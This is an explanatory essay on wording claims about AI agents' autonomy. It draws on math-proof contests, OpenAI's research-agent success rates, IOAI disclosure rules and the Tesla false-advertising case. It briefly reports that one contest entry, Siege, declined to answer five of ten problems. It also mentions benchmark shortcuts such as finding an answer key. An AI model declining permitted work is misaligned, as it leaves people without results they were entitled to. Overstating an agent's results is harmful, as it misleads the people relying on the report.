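For the four rediscovered solutions, the team read Aletheia's logs to make sure that it had not copied them from the literature. They could not rule out that the base model had absorbed the solutions indirectly, including during training. Reliance on an outside source affects how much credit Aletheia deserves, but neither the levels nor the card has a place to record it.

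### The second batch

After February, the organisers of First Proof decided to run every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the only way to be completely clear about prompts and human interaction. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, it had sometimes been hard to tell an AI's work from that of the mathematicians who guided or coaxed it.

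Each system had to be code that called publicly available models. It received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further interaction. The organisers ran each system on a fresh cloud computer they controlled, from which it could call its models and fetch research papers. Developers had to let the organisers publish the code, logs and outputs. The public-model rule excluded unreleased models like the one OpenAI had used in February, and the organisers turned down offers to test such models.

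The organisers describe the autonomy of the systems in this batch as "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in February. "Near" seems right, since the organisers controlled the computers that ran the harnesses but not the companies' servers that ran the models. People could still help beforehand. The mathematician Terence Tao helped develop the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and an OpenAI researcher wrote the prompt for OpenAI's entry.

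Thirty expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees assessed each proof, and the organisers made the final decision. A proof is listed as passed in the table if that decision was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions".

| System | Developers | Models it used | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | A team mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | Mainly GPT-5.5 Pro, with some use of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | $3,186 |
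| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Its own | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Momus's score may understate what it can do, because its developers reported signs that technical faults had corrupted the run.

Three of the four entries were harnesses that university teams had built around models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Human help during the run was almost excluded, so the open question was whether the harness or the underlying model deserved credit for a proof. The results partly answer this, because OpenAI's entry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, was the main model behind two of the harnesses, called once per problem with a standard prompt. Comparing it with those harnesses is close to an ablation, although Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* points out that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is itself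 several models combined in a framework that outsiders can't inspect.

UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at about 41 times the cost. The referees preferred the harness's attempt at Problem 8 and the plain model's attempt at Problem 10, but neither system passed either problem. Judged by passes alone, OpenAI's model accounts for the harness's score.

ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, Problems 3 and 5. Problem 5 concerns an equation with random noise. ProofCouncil's proof took a different route from the human solution, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro misquoted a published result at the crucial step of its attempt.

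It is less clear which part of ProofCouncil explains its better results. Scientific American stresses that its main model, when stuck, can consult a "council" that includes Claude and Gemini. But ProofCouncil also cost far more to run, at $313 on Problem 5 and $712 on Problem 3, compared with $11 and $16 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. More attempts by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro might have worked just as well. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed to run ProofCouncil without the other companies' models and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with ProofCouncil's budget.

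Nobody intervened in ProofCouncil's work, but it depended on OpenAI, its main supplier. On Problem 6, OpenAI's service returned a series of errors, the harness ran out of time, and ProofCouncil submitted nothing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the problem on a separate retry, and ProofCouncil had done at least as well on every other problem, so the organisers think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have produced an essentially flawless proof had the service worked.

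Some of the credit belonged to people who were not involved in the test. Problem 2 was a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands that its author, Richard Schwartz, had solved in a published paper. The three systems that passed it all adapted his proof. Two reused his labels for parts of the figure without citing the paper, and the third cited it only as background to a different part of the argument. The organisers remark that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism. The systems may have found the paper during the run or learned it in training. No person intervened in either case, but it is hard to call the central idea AI-generated, as Level A requires.

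### The third batch

In October 2026 the organisers tested five systems on ten more problems, again with 24 hours each and no human input. This time a wrong answer could lose points. The table combines the list of entrants from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) with the scores and search settings from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

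| System | Models it used | Web search | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its own | On | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | On | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | Off | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | Off | 0 |

All five were equally autonomous in the sense of acting without human intervention, but they differed greatly in what they relied on. Humanize was probably the most self-sufficient. It had no web search, and its developers ran its open-weight model themselves, so no AI company could have cut off its access to the model during the test. Humanize solved none of the problems, while ProofCouncil, which used models from three companies, solved the most.

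A harness didn't always help. MerLean could call GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the five it attempted.

First Proof (2026) says ProofCouncil did better than a single query to GPT-6 Astra because it used more computing. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra $36, which is consistent with this explanation, but the improvement could equally have come from the council of other models. First Proof also reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, that implies a June score of seven, one more than the number of its proofs that passed. Presumably, the organisers had credited it with the problem it lost because of OpenAI's errors.

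Referees now scored attribution separately from correctness. They judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. These scores cover the credit a proof gives to earlier mathematicians. The organisers list the models behind each entry, but the scores don't divide credit for the proof among them.

### "Autonomous" in papers outside the contest

Mathematicians and companies also announced AI results in 2026 from runs that no organiser had controlled. In an early example from January, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) states that a problem by Erdős was "fully resolved autonomously by AI". The paper explains a proof by Aristotle, the theorem prover that later helped to check the theorem about plasma. Its author adds that no earlier human solution had been found and that ChatGPT wrote a large part of the explanation. Aristotle's proof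 is in Lean, so a computer can check each step. This check doesn't show where the ideas came from, because it would also succeed if a person had suggested all of them.

The same limitation affects a much larger release from October, when OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written papers with results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, but that OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten. For the rest, readers can't check whether a prompt contained a mathematical hint.

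OpenAI disclosed more about selection. In February, it had said only that some proofs were the best of "a few attempts". This time, it said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover roughly 9% of them. It also said that a result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which, as Leech and colleagues note, rules out a swarm of thousands of agents for each problem. These figures give readers some idea of the system's scale, even where they can't see what people told it.

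*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* is more specific about outside help. It describes a test of a harness called Ansatz on the problems from First Proof's third batch, whose solutions were public by the time the paper appeared. The researchers ran Ansatz offline and removed the problem authors' statements about their solutions from its input, so that it had no access to the intended answers. A second language model then graded its results by comparing them with the published ones. The paper makes clear that this grading compared only the final statements and did not review the proofs.

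## How to word a claim about an agent that relies on outside help

The Ansatz paper states in a few sentences what help its system went without. The example agent consults another company's larger model at every step, but its developers describe it only as "fully autonomous". This is true if it means that no person intervened, and false if it means that the agent can do its tasks alone or sets its own goals. The developers can report whether a person intervened, what outside help the agent used, and who set its goals, without deciding which meaning is correct. Readers can then apply whichever definition suits their purpose.

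### What to state

Anyone who publishes a capability claim about an agent should give readers seven pieces of information:

1. The system and its version, which means the base model, the harness and the date of the test.
2. Which people were absent, and during which stages of the work.
3. The tools the agent could use, such as web search or a code interpreter.
4. Each external model, the company that hosts it, and how often the agent called it.
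5. Any oracle that users of the agent won't have, such as an answer key.
6. How the authors selected the outputs they report, including the number of attempts and who or what chose between them.
7. The agent's score without each major outside source.

The absence of people is the easiest of these to overstate. People choose the tasks and write the prompts before a run, and they select and correct the results afterwards, so "no human involvement" is usually true only of the run itself.

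Naming the stages the agent carried out solves this easily. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits a laboratory robot called Adam with autonomously discovering new knowledge about yeast, and lists what Adam did: it formed hypotheses, chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted the results. Readers can see that choosing yeast genetics as the subject isn't on the list. King also defines an "AI Scientist" as a system that combines such steps "with a specified degree of autonomy", so anyone who uses the term in this sense has to specify the degree.

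The number of calls an agent makes to another model doesn't show how much the agent needed that model, so the count should appear next to the agent's score without the model.

### Which sources belong in the headline

Seven items won't fit in a title, so authors must choose which sources to mention there. One workable test is whether removing a source would change the headline result. In the invented ablation, removing the larger model lowered the example agent's score from 60 to 9, so any statement of the 60 should mention that model. Removing web search lowered the score to 52, so whether to mention web search is less clear.

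The developers first need to know whether a drop of 8 tasks could be due to chance. If the agent lost 8 tasks without search and gained none, chance would produce a result this one-sided only about one time in 128. If it lost 20 tasks and gained 12, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. In that case, the developers should repeat the test before drawing a conclusion.

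Whether the drop matters also depends on the headline claim. "Our agent completes more than half of the tasks" is still true at 52, but "Our agent beats its nearest rival" is false if the rival completes 55. A headline that the drop would make false should mention search.

Testers should remove interchangeable sources of help, such as two search engines, at the same time. They can ignore electricity, hardware and anything else that doesn't do any of the task.

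Some results are hard to test this way. An agent that found a new proof might fail to find it again even with all its sources, so one failure without a source would prove little. In such cases, authors should mention the source and say that they haven't measured its effect.

### Five common phrases

"Without human intervention" is the most precise of the usual phrases. It concerns only people, so it doesn't imply that the agent worked without tools or other models, although a hasty reader may think it does. The claim still needs to include the period it covers, such as "between the start of a task and its result", and sometimes an exception, such as for restarting a crashed service. A person who does this supplies no ideas but may rescue a run that would otherwise have produced nothing. A restart at the right moment might have let ProofCouncil produce the answer it was missing in First Proof.

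"Fully autonomous" is much less clear, because "fully" suggests the top of a scale and readers may have different scales in mind. The European Commission puts systems that can run with no human involvement at the top. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an autonomous system can also change its own goal. The driving standard J3016 advises against using the word "autonomous" at all. Writers who have to use the phrase, perhaps because it appears in a contest's rules, should include the definition. Otherwise, it is better to leave the phrase out.

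"Unaided" ordinarily means without instruments as well as without help from people. Someone who sees a comet with the unaided eye has used no telescope. An agent that searches the web or consults a larger model is therefore not working unaided, even if no person helps it. The word suits a base model that uses no tools and answers from what it learned in training.

"End to end" describes how much of a job a system covers, and it misleads when the author has chosen convenient start and end points. A system that writes a research paper "end to end" may have started from a question that a person supplied, or finished with a draft that a person rewrote. It is clearer to state where the system's work starts and ends, as King does for The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that automated the work from generating an idea to a simulated peer review. Engineers also use "end to end" for a single network trained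 to turn raw input directly into the final output, so a reader who knows that sense could wrongly conclude that the example agent contains only one model.

"Self-contained" implies that the agent contains everything it needs. Software developers often use the word for a program that comes with all the code libraries it requires, but such a program may still call a hosted model. If the agent stops working when its computer is disconnected from the internet, only its installation is self-contained.

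### "On their own" in OpenAI's research report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks "on their own", and gives an "autonomous agent success rate" for particular kinds of work. The phrase "on their own" leaves a lot open, though it would be natural to shorten it to "unaided".

Both expressions concern people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the figures estimate how often agents succeeded without human intervention. They therefore don't show how the agents would have done without tools or help from other agents. Such help is common at OpenAI. An earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), includes "subagents", which the researchers' agents had started, in its count of agents running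 at once. If a subagent did most of a task, the task could still count as one that an agent completed on its own.

The estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied widely by type of work:

| Type of work | Estimated success without human intervention (%) |
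|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Communication | 69 |
| Analysis | 58 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25 |

The middle rows on communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which also reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI calls humans "still central to AI development" directly after its sentence about agents working on their own.

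The 46% is also a share of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not of all research at OpenAI. According to EconoTimes, the company warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could come from better choices of task.

An agent's success rate can be much lower if tasks in which someone intervened don't count as successes. According to OpenAI's September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If agents had completed 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the researchers excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for its November report, so readers shouldn't combine figures from the two reports.

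They also should not compare OpenAI's 46% with a similar figure from Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that Anthropic measures the share of research and development work that its model Claude "led", which was 26% in August. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which OpenAI's phrase "on their own" might seem to exclude. Anthropic also weights tasks by how long they would take a person.

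OpenAI could have avoided most of these ambiguities in one sentence: "In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that our researchers gave them, without human intervention during the task."

### The example claim, rewritten

The example agent's developers currently claim that "our fully autonomous agent completed 60 of 100 research tasks". Suppose that the small model is called Wren 2, the larger one Heron 5, and the company that hosts the larger one Northfield. (All three names are invented, as are the details below.) A title has room for only the most important source:

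> A Small Language Model Advised by a Larger One Completes 60 of 100 Research Tasks

An abstract can add the absence of people, the other main source and the results of the ablation:

> Our agent completed 60 of 100 research tasks with no human input between the start of a task and its answer. The agent ran on a small model, Wren 2, could search the web, and consulted a larger model, Northfield's Heron 5, at every step. It completed 9 tasks without access to Heron 5 and 52 without access to search.

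The methods section should contain everything else on the list:

> We tested the agent from 2 to 6 November 2026. Wren 2 ran on our computers in version 1.4 of our harness. At each step, the harness sent the full record of the task to Heron 5, which Northfield hosts. The agent made 1,400 of these calls, an average of 14 per task. Before the test, we wrote the agent's instructions and adjusted them on 20 practice tasks. During the test, nobody approved an action, answered a question or restarted a task. We ran each task once and scored every answer against a key that the agent could not consult. Without Heron 5 or search, the agent completed 7 tasks. We have not tested Heron 5 without Wren 2, so we do not know how much Wren 2 contributes.

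The developers may be reluctant to include the last sentence, but a buyer choosing between the two models would want to know that nobody has checked.

An agent that uses only a calculator needs far fewer words. Suppose that a company advertises a "fully autonomous payroll agent". It runs on the company's own computers and prepares 88 of 100 payslips correctly with a calculator, but only 61 without one. The company could write:

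> With a calculator as its only tool, our agent prepared 88 of 100 payslips correctly, with no human input after it received the timesheets.

The calculator passes the importance test, so the sentence should mention it. Few readers will think less of the agent for using it, because the hard part of payroll is deciding which rates and deductions apply. If the claim were about the agent's arithmetic, the company would also need to report the 61.

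A claim about an agent that had an answer key needs more drastic changes. Suppose that its developers write, "Our agent corrects its own mistakes and scores 84%." After each answer, their software compared it with the key and let the agent revise it only if it was wrong. The agent scored 70% on its first attempts, and 69% when it had to decide for itself what to revise. An accurate version would be:

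> Our agent answered 70% of questions correctly on its first attempt. When it revised its answers without help, its score fell to 69%. When an answer key showed which answers were wrong, its score rose to 84%, but users will not have this key.

Adding "with an answer key" to the original sentence wouldn't be enough, because readers would expect an agent that corrects its own mistakes to find them itself, and this agent learned of them from the key.

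### Disclosure rules already in use

Some contests already require entrants to disclose much of this. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for school students, added a separate track for AI models in August 2026. Each model had six hours on each of two days to solve three problems. The table compares the track's rules with the list above.

| What to state | What the IOAI rules require |
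|---|---|
| System and version | A distinct identifier for each model |
| People | People may only start the run, watch the output and restart services after a failure; entrants declare prompts and scaffolding that people wrote |
| Tools | Entrants declare internet access, code execution, search, outside libraries and private tools |
| External models | Entrants declare multiple agents and "any other material external resource", and are expected to publish the total tokens and cost |
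| Oracles | No separate declaration |
| Selection | No more than 50 submissions per problem |
| Score without each source | Not required |

The rule on human help is unusually exact. People may not solve, correct, debug, edit or improve an answer, and the model must submit its own work.

The rules require less detail about other models. An entrant whose model called a larger one would have to declare it as a material external resource, but wouldn't have to name its host or report the number of calls. The total cost in dollars and the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) show how much computing an entry used, but not which model did it. IOAI also doesn't define "material". One could define it with the importance test, so that a resource is material if the entry would have scored differently without it.

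The 50 submissions could also matter. If a model receives its score after each one, it gets partial information about which answers are correct, which it wouldn't have when working on a customer's new problem. An entrant could address this by reporting its first score alongside its best.

Outside contests, researchers have less to follow. Lassiter and Bent introduce the Agent Compendium, an online collection of criteria, metrics and benchmarks for agents. It is close to a checklist, but it helps researchers choose what to measure and doesn't tell them what they must report. One of the metrics they describe is the Tool Dexterity Index:

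index = sum of tool-use scores / number of opportunities to use tools

An agent gets 1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. If it had ten opportunities and made seven best uses, two misuses and ignored a better tool once, it would score (7 − 2 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.45. This measures how skilfully an agent uses its tools. The example agent could be nearly useless without the larger model and still score 1 by consulting it whenever that was the best choice.

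Lassiter and Bent also describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project that addresses some of the missing information. It runs agents in a common harness on nine benchmarks, accounts for differences in cost, and automatically checks the agents' logs for shortcuts. These checks could reveal that an agent had found an answer key, even if its developers hadn't noticed.

The Human-AI Interaction Card used in mathematics covers human contributions in more detail than either of these. An author could combine it with an IOAI-style tool declaration and would need to add only the number of calls to each external model and the ablation.

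### California's case against Tesla

Misleading wording can also have legal consequences. In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of false advertising. Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and had described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), cars with these features couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared, and still can't.

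An administrative law judge agreed that Tesla had broken state law and proposed suspending its manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently put the suspension of the manufacturer licence on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot". Tesla, which had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026, the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend either licence.

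Tesla is contesting the decision in court, arguing that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous" (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, 2026). The DMV had found the names misleading despite those statements. If Tesla's argument succeeds, accurate statements elsewhere can make up for a misleading name. Authors who put "fully autonomous" in a title and explain the larger model only in the methods section are relying on a similar defence.

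In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because nothing proved that all the customers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, which is a separate issue from whether the statement was false.

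The DMV case is a closer parallel for claims that hide an agent's dependence on people than for claims that hide its dependence on another model. Tesla's names hid the need for a human driver, and a company would be doing something similar if it sold a "fully autonomous" agent while its staff approved every action. The DMV did not have to consider a company that failed to disclose its agent's reliance on a larger model.

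### Objections to fuller wording

Readers may skip a claim full of qualifications, so it makes sense to keep most of the details out of the title, but the most important ones are short. Tesla needed only one extra word to tell drivers that they had to supervise the car. "Our fully autonomous agent completed 60 of 100 tasks" has nine words. "Our agent, advised by a larger model, completed 60 of 100 tasks without human input" has fifteen, and from it readers learn that the agent had help from another model but not from a person.

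Short claims aren't always easier to understand. Lassiter and Bent cite research in which users were unsure what their agents could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Slightly longer claims could have prevented some of this confusion.

The importance test keeps the list of dependencies short by leaving out whatever does no part of the task or makes no difference to the result. This addresses the objection that a complete list would never end because every system depends on something. Training is a harder case because a small model may owe most of its ability to a larger model whose answers its developers used to train it. No one can remove that influence afterwards, but a user of the small model won't need the larger one. Authors can mention such training when they describe the system, and have the claim itself cover only the help that the agent receives while it works.

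The most practical objection is that suppliers keep details secret. Northfield might not disclose whether Heron 5 is one model or several, or when it last changed. The developers can still report the service's name, the dates of their test and the number of calls, and add that Northfield doesn't disclose the rest. They can also measure how much the service contributes by disconnecting it, which they can do without knowing how it works or getting Northfield's cooperation.

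Secrecy is a bigger problem when the developers own the hidden parts. IOAI lets entrants disclose information to its jury in confidence, but gives awards only to models that the public can use and whose results the jury can reproduce. It ranks internal models for reference only. This is a fair compromise for a contest, though readers still have to trust the jury about anything they can't see. They are in a similar position with a recent assessment of how much AI has sped up development at Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration it measured, but according to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
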